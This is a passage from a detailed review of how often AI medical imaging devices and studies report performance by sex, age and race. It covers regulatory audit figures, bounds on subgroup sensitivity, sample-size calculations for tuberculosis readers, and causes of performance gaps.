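Registered trials are a better place to look for careful reporting, because researchers usually set out a trial's design in advance. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined the 34 American devices with registered trials mentioned in the earlier section on the market. Nine of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis. Five did so by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity. The share of trials with results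 by group, 26%, is the highest in any of the audits, but only three of the trials tested radiology products.

### The audits side by side

The table's percentages are out of all the documents in each set, including any that the auditors set aside. "Not counted" means that the auditors did not measure the item separately.

| Audit | Documents | Described patients | Gave results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
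| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692 FDA summaries, 1995–2023 | Any characteristic 22.1%; age 19.4%; race or ethnicity 3.6% | Not counted |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 FDA summaries, 1995–2023 | 4.5%, probably race or ethnicity only | 8.7% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 FDA summaries, up to August 2024 | Sex subgroups 16.1%; age subgroups 13.0% | Not counted |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 FDA summaries, 2024 | Sex 43.5%; race or ethnicity 15.5% | Not counted |
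| Salih and colleagues | 1,105 FDA summaries, 2021–2025 | Not counted | 11.8%, including other evidence on fairness |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 20 Japanese package inserts | Age, sex and ethnicity together 0% | 0% |
| Ong and colleagues | 268 ophthalmology studies, 2020–2023 | Sex or gender 58.6%; race, ethnicity or ancestry 35.8% | Not counted |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 34 registered trials | Not counted | 26.5% |
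| Walston and colleagues | 545 radiology studies, 2010–2024 | Any characteristic 71.9% | 15.2% |

The five American audits overlap heavily because they all draw on the same FDA list, so their agreement is weaker support than five separate bodies of evidence would be. Most of the devices are radiology products, so the summaries and the Osaka studies often concern the same software. The Japanese inserts and the eye studies are more independent tests. Even so, in every set where auditors looked for results by group, at least 70% of the documents had none.

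### Why summaries improved faster than journal studies

Reporting in American device summaries has clearly increased. Lin and colleagues found results by group for 11 of 437 devices from before 2021 (2.5%) and for 49 of 254 from 2021 onwards (19.3%). Salih and colleagues' fairness figures show the rise continuing to 2025. In the Osaka review, however, the odds that a journal study gave results by group rose by only about 4% a year, and the increase was not statistically significant.

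The wide margin of error in the Osaka estimate probably does not explain the whole difference, because its upper limit was growth of about 13% a year. If Salih and colleagues excluded the same share of summaries every year, the odds of finding evidence on fairness grew by about 31% a year. But the smallest rise their figures allow would be 6% a year, so the two trends could be closer than they look.

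The summaries also had more room to improve. Their rate before 2021 was 2.5%, far below that of the journals. It later rose to 19.3%, close to the 15% in the Osaka review, but both rates are still low.

Another likely reason is that every maker selling in the United States answers to the same regulator. In January 2021 the FDA published an action plan for AI software that addressed bias, among other things, and Lin and colleagues chose 2021 as their dividing line because of the agency's recommendations that year. If FDA reviewers start asking for results by sex, the whole industry has to respond. Journal studies come from hundreds of research teams and many journals, and no single body can make the same demand of them all. But a comparison of devices before and after 2021 cannot prove that the FDA caused the change, because the devices and public concern about bias also changed over those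 years.

Timing may also play a part. The Osaka search was too early to include 2025, the year with the highest fairness figure. Walston and colleagues also fitted a single trend to the whole period since 2010, which would make a recent increase harder to see.

The eye studies do not show clearly whether journals are improving. Ong and colleagues reported that the share of studies giving race, ethnicity or ancestry was 46% in 2020, 24% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 35% in 2023. The 2021 figure amounts to 20 of that year's 83 studies, yet the same paper reports that 72% of the 43 NIH-funded studies among them, or 31 studies, gave race. At least one set of yearly figures is therefore wrong.

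Reporting on fairness improved over time, but Salih and colleagues found no sign that newer summaries were more likely to have evidence on at least three of the team's six principles (odds ratio 1.02 a year, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.19). Over the same period, evidence on usability, such as tests with clinicians, fell from 36% of included summaries to 16%.

### Undisclosed and uncollected data

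An audit of public documents cannot show why a device summary has no results by sex. The maker may have given those results to the regulator, which left them out of the public document. The maker may instead have known each patient's sex but never calculated a breakdown, or calculated one and never submitted it. It is also possible that nobody recorded the patients' sex.

Research on dementia devices shows how much a single public source can miss. In *Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis and Management of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025) identified 24 devices on the American market, most of which measure the volume of brain structures on scans, and compared the FDA's summaries with journal articles about the same devices. HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited Demographic Data Transparency Found in Evidence Supporting FDA-Authorized AI Devices*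 gives the counts from the version in the medical journal *JAMA*.

| Validation data for 24 dementia devices | FDA summaries | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Any validation data | 2 | 10 |
| Patients' age | 0 | 8 |
| Patients' sex | 1 | 7 |
| Patients' race or ethnicity | 1 | 0 |

The summaries did not give the age of the validation patients for any of the 24 devices, but articles gave it for eight. The articles may describe different tests from the ones the makers submitted, so the FDA may not have had the ages on file. Still, the articles show that a blank in a summary is weak evidence that nobody has the data. Chen and colleagues found no information on training or validation data in either source for 12 of the devices.

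Lin and colleagues searched two research databases for each of their 691 devices and found peer-reviewed articles on 272 (39%). For the other 419, the summary may be the only public account of how the product performs. The share with an article was lower for devices from 2021 onwards (32%) than for older ones (44%), perhaps because researchers have had less time to publish.

Regulators hold more information than they publish, and none of these audits had access to confidential files. Kikuchi and colleagues also did not examine the Japanese regulator's published review reports, which they acknowledge may contain further details. The finding that no Japanese product has results by age or sex therefore applies only to package inserts.

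In other cases there was probably little to disclose. Windecker and colleagues found that 218 of the 903 American summaries (24%) stated that the maker had done no clinical study, and another 180 did not specify whether there had been one. The 218 devices therefore had no clinical study to break down by sex or age, though their makers may still have tested the software on stored scans and described that as laboratory testing.

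Sometimes the data that researchers receive lacks demographic information. In one of the eye studies, the researchers explained that "patient ethnicity was not provided in our data set's metadata". The hospital may never have asked patients for it, or someone may have removed it before sharing the images. Either way, the researchers could not have reported results by ethnicity.

The Osaka counts suggest that the explanation differs by characteristic. Of the 366 studies that gave the number of men and women, 307 did not give separate results for each. Those researchers knew the sex of their patients, so they either did not run the comparison or did not publish it. For race and ethnicity, 500 of the 545 studies gave no breakdown of patients. Some of those teams may have had the information and left it out, but many probably never had it.

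## How low a group's result can be behind a good overall score

Many studies in the Osaka review report only an overall score and the number of men and women. Walston and colleagues give a formula for the lowest sensitivity a group could have in such a study. In their main example, based on the Lunit chest X-ray reader, an overall sensitivity of 84% is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 66% in women. For smaller groups, the lowest possible figure is often zero. The formula is correct, but they put the wrong share into it, so the true limit can be much lower or higher than the one they report.

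### Deriving the formula

Suppose 100 patients have the disease, 47 women and 53 men. With a sensitivity of 84%, the product flags 84 of them and misses 16. The overall figure does not show how many of those 16 are women. In the worst case for women, all 16 are, so the product finds 31 of the 47 women (66%) and all 53 men.

The same reasoning works for any group. Let S be the overall sensitivity, x the group's share of the patients with the disease, g the sensitivity in the group, and r the sensitivity in everyone else. The overall figure is an average weighted by size:

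S = xg + (1 − x)r

Solving for the group's sensitivity gives:

g = [S − (1 − x)r] / x

The better the product does on everyone else, the worse it must do on the group to produce the same S. Since r cannot be more than 1, setting r = 1 gives the lowest possible g:

g ≥ [S − (1 − x)] / x = 1 − (1 − S)/x

With an overall score of S = 0.84 and a share of x = 0.47 for the women, the lowest score the women could have is 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. For the men, whose share is 53%, it is 70%. If the formula gives a negative number, the lowest possible score is zero.

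Social scientists have used this limit since 1953, when Duncan and Davis published it as the "method of bounds". They needed it because ballots are secret. Officials know how many people in a precinct voted and how many residents are black, but not how many black residents voted. King, Rosen and Tanner (2004), in *Information in Ecological Inference*, describe a precinct where 88% of voting-age residents were black and turnout among all voting-age residents was 19%. Black turnout cannot have been above 22%, but white turnout could have been anything from 0% to 100%. An average limits the possible results for a group that makes up most of the total much more tightly than those for a small group.

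### Racial and ethnic groups

The floor is zero when the group's share of patients is no larger than the share the product misses, because the product could have missed everyone in the group. Walston and colleagues calculated floors for racial and ethnic groups using each group's median share across the datasets that reported it, apparently rescaling the shares to add up to 100%.

| Group | Share of patients | Floor at 80% overall | At 85% | At 90% | At 95% |
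|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64.8% | 69.1% | 76.9% | 84.6% | 92.3% |
| Asian | 14.0% | 0% | 0% | 28.7% | 64.4% |
| Black | 9.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 49.2% |
| Hispanic | 6.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |
| Other | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With an overall score of 85%, the product misses 15% of patients, which is more than the entire Asian group, so its score for Asian patients could be as low as zero. The text beside the table gives slightly different shares, 60% for White patients and 14.5% for Asian patients, but they don't change this minimum.

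A buyer may instead want to know how high the overall sensitivity must be to guarantee at least 80% in a group. Rearranging the formula gives 1 − 0.2x, where x is the group's share. The overall sensitivity would have to be 90.6% for a group with a 47% share, 97.2% for a 14% share and 99.1% for a 4.5% share. Among the tuberculosis datasets that Walston and colleagues tabulated, the highest overall sensitivity was 97%.

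### The share that belongs in the formula

Sensitivity is calculated only from patients with the disease, so x in the formula must be the group's share of those patients. Walston and colleagues instead used the group's share of the whole test set. Their 47% is the average proportion of women among all patients, including those without the disease.

A group's share of the patients equals its share of those with the disease only if the disease is equally common in the group and in everyone else. If women are 47% of the patients but 30% of those with the disease, the lowest possible sensitivity for women is 1 − 0.16/0.30, or about 47% instead of 66%. In the example with 100 ill patients, 30 would be women, and all 16 missed patients could be among them.

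A share of 30% is realistic for tuberculosis. Swartwood, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in tuberculosis prevalence by sex in low- and middle-income countries*, combined 102 surveys with 4.7 million participants and found the disease about twice as common in men as in women (a ratio of 2.02). To convert a group's share of all patients, c, into its share of the ill, let k be the prevalence in the group divided by the prevalence in everyone else:

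x = ck / (ck + 1 − c)

For women, c is 0.47 and k is 1/2.02, which gives x = 0.305. The World Health Organization's estimates of new cases show a smaller difference between the sexes, with 5.8 million men and 3.7 million women in 2024, according to *Sex differences in tuberculosis incidence*. With those figures, women would be 39% of the ill (x = 0.39), and their lowest possible result would be 59%.

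The mistake matters because a group's real result can fall below a floor based on the wrong share. For example, *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008), which involved no AI, analysed 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test and then a more definitive examination. Women without human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes cervical cancer, were 70% of the total but only 73 of the 355 with an abnormality, or 21%. The smear test detected 64% of the abnormalities in these women and 95% in women with the virus, or about 89% overall. Putting 70% into the formula gives a supposed floor of 84%, which is 20 points above the real result. The correct share of 21% gives a floor of about 45%, well below the real result.

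The correction can go in either direction. Bosman, Ayakaka and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays*, tested the tuberculosis reader CAD4TB on patients who came to clinics with symptoms. Women made up 55% of the patients, and the published percentages imply that they made up about 68% of those with tuberculosis, the reverse of the usual pattern. This made the floor for women higher than their share of all patients would suggest, and the floor for men lower, at 68% instead of 77%. The software's actual sensitivity was 94.6% in women and 79.5% in men, with wide ranges of uncertainty. Assuming that most of the patients with tuberculosis were men, as in the surveys, would have given the wrong floors for both sexes.

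So a paper needs to state how many patients *with the disease* were in each group. The Osaka review accepted a count of men and women, which does not show this. If few patients are ill, almost all of them could be of one sex, so that count does not rule out very low sensitivity in the other.

Walston and colleagues also offer the formula for accuracy, the share of all patients whom the product classifies correctly. In that case, the formula should use the group's share of the whole test set. For specificity, it should use the group's share of the patients without the disease.

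### Why the floor is not an estimate

A group reaches its floor only if the product makes no mistakes on anyone else. That is unlikely for a product that misses 16% of patients overall. The table below shows the sensitivity in women implied by an overall sensitivity of 84% and various results for men.

| Sensitivity in men | In women, if they are 47% of the ill | In women, if they are 30% of the ill |
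|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66% | 47% |
| 95% | 72% | 58% |
| 88% | 79% | 75% |
| 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 80% | 89% | 93% |

If the product in the original example detects 88% of ill men instead of 100%, it detects about 79% of ill women, and the gap is 9 points instead of 34. In the last row, the same overall score is compatible with better results for women than for men. Walston and colleagues do not mention this possibility when they warn that underrepresented groups may do worse than the overall figure. Duncan and Davis's method includes an upper limit of S/x or 100%, whichever is lower. For women in the example the limit is 100%, so the product could detect anywhere from 66% to 100% of ill women.

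A small group's sensitivity can be far below everyone else's even under more reasonable assumptions. The gap between everyone else and the group is (r − S)/x, so a small x turns a slight lead for the majority into a large gap. Suppose the overall sensitivity S is 85%, the group's share of the ill x is 14%, and the product detects r = 88% of everyone else. Although 88% would not look suspicious next to an average of 85%, the group's sensitivity would have to be 67%, which is 21 points lower than everyone else's. This is a better argument for publishing results by group than the possibility of zero sensitivity, which requires perfect or near-perfect detection in everyone else.

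The calculation by Walston and colleagues proves that a good overall score alone guarantees little for a small group, but it is not evidence that any product performs as badly as the formula allows. The formula contains nothing about AI, sex or race and gives the same floor for any group of the same size, so concern about a particular group still needs support from measured gaps. Walston and colleagues write that they are "not questioning" the published results of the studies they reviewed.

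### Whether other studies can narrow the range

In *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025), Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues call the limits from the method of bounds "sharp", meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or an added assumption. They also note that the range between these limits is often too wide to be of much use.

One way to get more data would be to compare studies. If a product's sensitivity were lower in studies where women made up a larger share of the ill, it might work less well for women. Goodman worked out the statistics of this approach, also in 1953. The method gives the right answer only if each group's own result is unrelated to the make-up of the sample. According to King and colleagues, its users often get impossible answers, such as percentages below 0 or above 100.

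Radiology studies would probably not meet Goodman's condition. A clinic that sees more women may also have different scanners or patients at an earlier stage of disease. Early disease is generally harder to detect, so sensitivity could be lower there for both sexes, and someone comparing studies would wrongly attribute the lower sensitivity to the share of women.

Elzayn and colleagues propose a compromise in which researchers assume only the direction of certain differences, not their size. They applied it to Covid-19 vaccination among Republicans and Democrats in the United States and narrowed the range of possible gaps between the parties by about 67%. But they supported this assumption with individual vaccination records for about a million people. For most radiology products, the equivalent would be results by group from at least some test sites, and few studies publish those.

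### Patients outside the test set

The floor is calculated for the patients in one test set and may not hold for a hospital's own patients, even if the product and the proportion of women are the same. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) that a test's sensitivity varies with how common and how advanced the disease is among the people tested. Their hypothetical test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity of 97% in a study of hospital patients and 72% in the general population. If women were 47% of the infected people in both, the lowest possible sensitivity for women would be 94% in the hospital study and 40% in the general population.

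Walston and colleagues calculated the 66% in the Osaka example from averages across many studies. The weighted-average equation holds exactly only within a single set of patients, so the 66% is not a limit for any actual set of patients. Calculating a limit for the Lunit reader would require the number of ill women and the number of missed patients in each study.

The formula also treats the observed percentages as exact. In a test set with 47 ill women, each additional woman the model misses lowers its sensitivity for women by about 2 percentage points, so chance alone can produce a visible gap between the sexes.

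## How many patients a comparison between groups needs

A tuberculosis study needs about 140 men and 140 women with the disease to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference in sensitivity between the sexes. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of 21 published tuberculosis datasets are too small for that. Small studies can still be useful if they publish their counts for each sex, because other researchers can combine the counts.

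### Chance gaps and statistical power

Suppose a product detects 90% of ill women and 90% of ill men, and a study tests it on 50 of each. By chance, it might find 47 of the women and 42 of the men, a gap of 10 percentage points. In 95% of studies this size, chance would produce a gap of no more than about 12 points in either direction. Researchers therefore call a gap statistically significant only if it is larger than that.

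This rule limits false alarms but makes real differences easy to miss. If the product really detected 95% of ill women and 85% of ill men, most studies with 50 ill women and 50 ill men would find a gap of less than 12 points and report no significant difference. Statistical power is the chance that a study of a given size detects a real difference of a given size. Here it is about 38%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which still means missing a real difference one time in five.

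### The tuberculosis calculation

Walston and colleagues chose tuberculosis for their example because the World Health Organization (WHO) has set a target sensitivity of about 90% and because tuberculosis papers often report prevalence. They asked how many patients a study needs to tell a sensitivity of 95% in one sex from 85% in the other. The formula is:

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

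Here n is the number of ill patients needed in each group, p is the target sensitivity (0.90), and p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' sensitivities (0.95 and 0.85). The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Putting in the numbers gives:

n = (0.832 + 0.351)² / 0.10² ≈ 140

Only ill patients count towards sensitivity, so the sample size for each sex is the number of ill patients needed divided by the prevalence. If 10% of the patients have tuberculosis, the study needs 1,399 patients of each sex, or 2,798 in all.

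Walston and colleagues call this "a precision of 5%", which is easy to misread. One group is 5 points above the 90% target and the other is 5 points below it, so the gap between them is 10 points. A study of this size would detect a 5-point gap less than 30% of the time.

They also call the formula the "Wilson confidence interval equation", but it is the usual sample-size formula for comparing two proportions. The real Wilson interval, published in 1927, gives the uncertainty around a single percentage. If a product detects x of n ill patients, so that the observed sensitivity is p̂ = x/n, the 95% interval is:

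[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For example, if a product detects 125 of 139 ill patients, its observed sensitivity is 90%, and the Wilson interval runs from roughly 84% to 94%. The Wilson interval is especially useful for small groups. If a product detects all nine ill patients in a group, the simplest textbook method gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 70% to 100%.

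The wrong name doesn't affect the figure of 140, but only by coincidence, because about 140 ill patients are also enough to estimate a single sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points. A comparison with 90% power instead of 80% would need 187 ill patients in each group, but the single estimate would still need about 140.

Studies planned to measure overall accuracy are usually too small for comparisons between groups. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, suggest that a 95% confidence interval should be no more than 10 percentage points wide. For a sensitivity of 90% and a prevalence of 10%, their formula gives 1,383 patients, of whom 138 are ill. A comparison between the sexes needs about that many ill patients of each sex, so about twice as many patients overall.

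An older rule of thumb leads to the same problem. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. Even 200 such patients would leave only about 100 of each sex. Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advises calculating the sample size for each model and setting instead of using rules of thumb, because many validation studies are too small to give reliable answers.

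### The study in Lesotho and South Africa

Walston and colleagues took their 10% prevalence from the CAD4TB study by Bosman and colleagues and also used it as their example of a study that is too small. It had 1,232 patients in total, fewer than the 1,399 needed for each sex. Bosman and colleagues had planned for 1,383 participants, enough to estimate overall sensitivity within a margin of 5 percentage points.

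The published percentages imply that about 93 women and 44 men in the analysis had tuberculosis. With those numbers, the study had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap.

But Bosman and colleagues did publish results by sex. The software found about 88 of the 93 women and 35 of the 44 men, a gap of 15 percentage points. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.013, which would be significant if this were the only comparison. Low power makes a study likely to miss a real difference, so it does not invalidate a difference the study found.

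With only 44 ill men, the estimated size of the gap is unreliable. An observed gap had to be about 11 points or more to reach significance, so if the true gap were 5 points, any study this size that found a significant gap would have overestimated it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 28 points.

The same study had enough patients to compare specificity, because more than 1,000 did not have tuberculosis. Specificity was 57.7% in women (95% interval 53.6% to 61.7%) and 80.4% in men (76.6% to 83.7%). The software therefore flagged women more often than men, whether or not they had tuberculosis, which would happen if women tended to get higher scores and the same threshold applied to both sexes. A reader who saw only the sensitivities would conclude that the software worked better for women.

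### Recounting the 21 datasets

Walston and colleagues applied their formula to 21 datasets from 16 tuberculosis studies. They calculated two thresholds for each dataset, one using the sensitivity the study reported and one using the 90% target. A dataset is too small if it has fewer patients of either sex than the threshold. Fourteen datasets are too small under each threshold, though not the same fourteen in both cases.

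| Datasets | Using the reported sensitivity | Using 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 13 datasets | Too small | Too small |
| One with 646 patients | Large enough | Too small |
| One with 929 patients | Too small | Large enough |
| 6 datasets | Large enough | Large enough |

The two exceptions differ because chance affects a sensitivity of 70% more than one of 95%. At its reported sensitivity of 94%, the dataset of 646 patients needs only 168 of each sex, and it has 206 women. At a sensitivity of 90%, it would need 283, so it falls short. The dataset of 929 patients has 282 women, which is well below the 621 of each sex it would need at its reported sensitivity of 71% but just above the 270 it would need at 90%.

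It passes only because of an error in the table. The data come from *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis* (Nash, Kadavigere and colleagues, 2020), which tested the product qXR on 317 patients with tuberculosis and 612 without. The prevalence is therefore 34% (317 of 929), but Walston and colleagues give 51.8%, which is 317 divided by 612. With the right prevalence, the dataset would need about 410 patients of each sex at 90% sensitivity, so it is too small on both tests. Only 80 of the women had tuberculosis. The corrected count is 14 of 21 using the reported sensitivities and 15 of 21 using 90%.

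The thresholds also assume that tuberculosis is equally common in both sexes, although in surveys it is about twice as common in men. The six datasets that pass both tests would still have enough women with tuberculosis at that ratio.

The total number of patients is a poor guide to a dataset's usefulness. One dataset has 5,887 patients, but only about 16 had tuberculosis. Another has 3,047 patients, about five of whom had the disease. Nash and colleagues got far more patients with tuberculosis from a much smaller study by choosing cases from hospital laboratory records. Reaching 140 patients with tuberculosis of each sex this way costs less than X-raying thousands of people, but a sensitivity measured in hospital patients may not hold in a screening programme.

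### Smaller differences and smaller groups

Halving the difference a study has to detect roughly quadruples the number of patients it needs. To tell a sensitivity of 92.5% from 87.5%, a study needs about 563 ill patients of each sex, or more than 11,000 patients in all at 10% prevalence. At most two of the 21 datasets, those with 12,890 and 23,954 patients, are large enough. A 5-point gap still matters to patients, because the product misses five more out of every 100 ill people of one sex than of the other.

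Comparisons involving small ethnic groups also need very large studies. The supplement by Walston and colleagues gives a version of the formula for groups of unequal size, but no worked example. The table below applies it to a sensitivity of 85% in the smaller group and 95% in everyone else, with the same 80% power and 10% prevalence. The 14%, 9.8% and 4.5% in the table are the typical shares of Asian, Black and "other" patients in the Osaka data.

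| Group's share of ill patients | Ill patients needed in the group | Ill patients needed in all | Total patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 140 | 280 | 2,800 |
| 14% | 89 | 640 | 6,400 |
| 9.8% | 86 | 870 | 8,700 |
| 4.5% | 82 | 1,820 | 18,200 |

A small group needs fewer ill patients than it would if the two groups were the same size, because the large comparison group adds little uncertainty. But it still needs at least about 79, however many other patients the study includes. If researchers recruit patients as they come, they have to continue until they have enough people from the small group. Deliberately recruiting more people from that group would require far fewer patients in total.

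Studies need still more patients when researchers combine characteristics. Suppose 9.8% of the ill are Black, half of those patients are women and 30% of those women are over 65. Older Black women would then be about 1.5% of the ill. A study would need around 54,000 patients to detect a 10-point gap for them, more than twice the number in the largest tuberculosis dataset. At 10% prevalence, a study of about 1,100 patients, the median size of the 77 studies in the Osaka review, would include one or two older Black women with the disease.

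Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, ran into this problem when they tested a method for auditing clinical risk models on simulated patients, for whom they knew which differences were real. Each simulated disease had 12,000 patients, but the smallest group combining race and insurance, uninsured Black patients, had only 30 people in the test data, about three of whom had the disease. By their formula, the smallest detectable gap was then 102 percentage points. A gap cannot exceed 100 points, so the audit could not have detected any gap.

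The audit found no significant difference by age in any of the 16 simulated diseases. Roy and colleagues warn against concluding that age made no difference, because the average gap was 11 points and the smallest detectable gap was 33. Their separate table of power by group size is not safe to use for planning because its figures are inconsistent. For groups of 1,000, it lists a smallest detectable gap of 4.6 points but only a 15% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points.

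Small groups are a problem when developers build a model as well as when they test it. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) calculated how precisely a kidney injury model developed on data from 795 people would predict individual patients' risk. The 95% uncertainty interval around a prediction averaged 13 percentage points for White patients and 35 for Asian patients. Such a model could therefore be less reliable for Asian patients, and a typical validation study would include too few of them to show it.

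### Combining small studies

Walston and colleagues write that the 14 datasets may be "underpowered for post-hoc subgroup meta-analysis". This wording is confusing, since a meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, often because each is too small to settle the question alone. A dataset that is too small for its own comparison between men and women can still contribute to a meta-analysis.

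One of the 16 studies supplied six of the 21 datasets, and five of those six fail both tests individually. Together, the six contain about 700 people with tuberculosis, of whom about 290 would be women if the disease were equally common in both sexes. That is more than enough to detect a 10-point gap, as long as the six sites used the same software and threshold.

Walston and colleagues also write that no product has enough studies for an adequately powered meta-analysis by sex, but six of the ten CAD4TB studies they found each had enough patients of both sexes to pass their threshold. Together, those six should have more than enough patients. If they can't be combined, the reason must be something other than size, such as missing results by sex or different software versions.

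To combine studies properly, researchers have to compare the sexes within each study and then average the differences. Pooling all the patients can produce a false gap between the sexes. Suppose that a product detects 95% of ill patients of both sexes at one clinic, which has 80 ill women and 20 ill men. At a second clinic, with 20 ill women and 80 ill men, it detects 75% of both sexes because the X-ray machine is older. Pooling the patients gives detection rates of 91% for women and 79% for men, although the rates were equal within each clinic.

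Each study therefore needs to publish four numbers for each sex: how many patients had the disease, how many of these the product flagged, how many patients did not have the disease, and how many of these the product flagged. This takes little effort and is useful even when the study has only a dozen ill women. About ten studies like the one by Bosman and colleagues would be enough to detect a 5-point gap, if the gap were about the same everywhere. If it varied from place to place, researchers would need more studies, but they could start to find out why it varied.

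Tuberculosis is a promising field for this work because at least half of the 16 tuberculosis studies already have results by sex, compared with 14% of the sex-relevant studies in the whole review. Besides the study by Bosman and colleagues, the Osaka supplement lists seven with such results, including the two largest of the 16.

If researchers published results by sex only when they found a large gap, a meta-analysis of those results would exaggerate the true difference. Journals could prevent this by asking for the counts from every study, whatever they show.

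### False alarms from many comparisons

The more groups researchers compare, the more likely they are to find a difference that is due only to chance. At the usual 5% threshold, one comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With eight independent comparisons, the chance of at least one is 34%, and with 20 it is 64%.

Bosman and colleagues planned comparisons by eight characteristics: sex, age, HIV status, history of tuberculosis, smoking, alcohol use, body mass index and country. They found two significant differences in CAD4TB's AUC, one by history of tuberculosis (p = 0.02) and one by country (p = 0.04). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.006 for eight. Neither result meets that threshold, and neither does the 15-point gap in sensitivity between women and men (p of about 0.013). All three differences could be real,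 but they need confirmation in other patients.

Correcting for false alarms makes real differences harder to detect. With the threshold for eight comparisons, the tuberculosis calculation requires about 228 ill patients of each sex instead of 140. The correction is also too strict when the comparisons overlap, as they do if most of the smokers are men.

The standard advice in medical statistics is to choose a few groups before looking at the data, report every comparison and treat an unexpected finding as provisional until another study repeats it. Researchers should also test the difference between groups directly rather than check each group separately against a target. In the study by Bosman and colleagues, the intervals for both women (87.9% to 98.2%) and men (64.7% to 90.2%) include the WHO's 90% target. Someone who checked only that would conclude that both sexes might meet the target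 and would overlook the gap between them.

None of this is a reason to withhold results. Researchers can publish a table of counts by sex, age and ethnicity without claiming to know which differences are real. The risk is that someone will pick the largest difference and present it as a discovery.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes making audits of many groups more reliable by using one type of test for large groups and another for small ones, where the usual approximations fail. The method compares how often a system gives each group a positive result, not how often the result is right, so it would need adapting to compare sensitivity. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a thesis that includes this work, Ferrara (2026) argues that auditors who apply one fixed limit to every group raise false alarms in small groups and miss real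 differences in large ones. Ferrara recommends that they identify a "no-power zone", where a group is too small for the data to reveal unfairness. Labelling such groups in a device summary would help readers see when an audit was too small to find a difference.

Even very large databases have too few patients in many groups for a reliable comparison. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, used about 50,000 admissions to compare how accurately two models predicted intensive care deaths in each of 158 groups chosen in advance. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference in accuracy was distinguishable from a preset minimum in nine groups, but only one of those, patients with heart conditions, was large enough for adequate statistical power. Heart patients aged 80 and over scored highest on Adu Bonsu's measure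 of vulnerability, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

Researchers who choose groups in advance can also miss differences in groups they have not thought of. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) propose a method that repeatedly splits the patients to find groups in which a model performs differently. They tried it on six models that predict death after a heart attack. Age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure were consistently associated with differences in performance. Because the method searches many possible groups, researchers should test any group it finds on new patients before treating the difference as established.

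## Measured differences in performance between patient groups

Researchers have found that medical AI, including products on sale, performs better for some patient groups than others. One breast-screening product wrongly flagged women aged 75 and over more than twice as often as women under 50, and missed more cancers in Black women than in White women. Research models that read chest X-rays have shown larger gaps, although some of those figures are based on very few patients. It is less clear how often the software causes these gaps, because groups also differ in how common and advanced their disease is and in how hospitals take their images.

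### How a gap can arise

Researchers usually attribute performance gaps between patient groups to too few training images from a group, shortcuts based on sex or race, or flawed diagnostic labels. Most experiments on these causes use noncommercial models that academics train on public image collections. The best-known experiments on scarce images and on shortcuts date from 2020 and 2022, and later work has complicated both explanations.

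Training reduces a network's average error over all its example images. A group that supplies 5% of the images has little influence on that average, so learning features that matter only for that group barely reduces it. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested this with chest X-rays. They trained networks on sets ranging from all men to all women, and tested them on both sexes. The networks did consistently worse on whichever sex was scarce in training. Since the researchers deliberately varied the mix of patients, this is good evidence that imbalance can cause a performance gap by itself.

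However, imbalance does not explain every gap. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained the same type of network on each of three public collections and tested each network on other patients from its own collection. The AUCs below are averages over six labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart.

| Collection | Women's share of images | AUC in women | AUC in men |
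|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (California) | 34% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ChestX-ray14 (Maryland) | 45% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 53% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Rafferty and Rajan's Spanish figures for sex and age contradict their conclusion that performance closely follows each group's share of the training data. Performance was worse for women even in the Spanish collection, where they were the majority. The AUC was 0.82 for patients over 65, who supplied 63% of the Spanish images, and 0.97 for patients aged 40 to 64, who supplied 31%.

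Those figures are also less precise than they look. The paper gives no margins of error for them. The Spanish data included only 48 images of a collapsed lung, about five of which would have been in the test set, yet collapsed lung counts for a sixth of the average.

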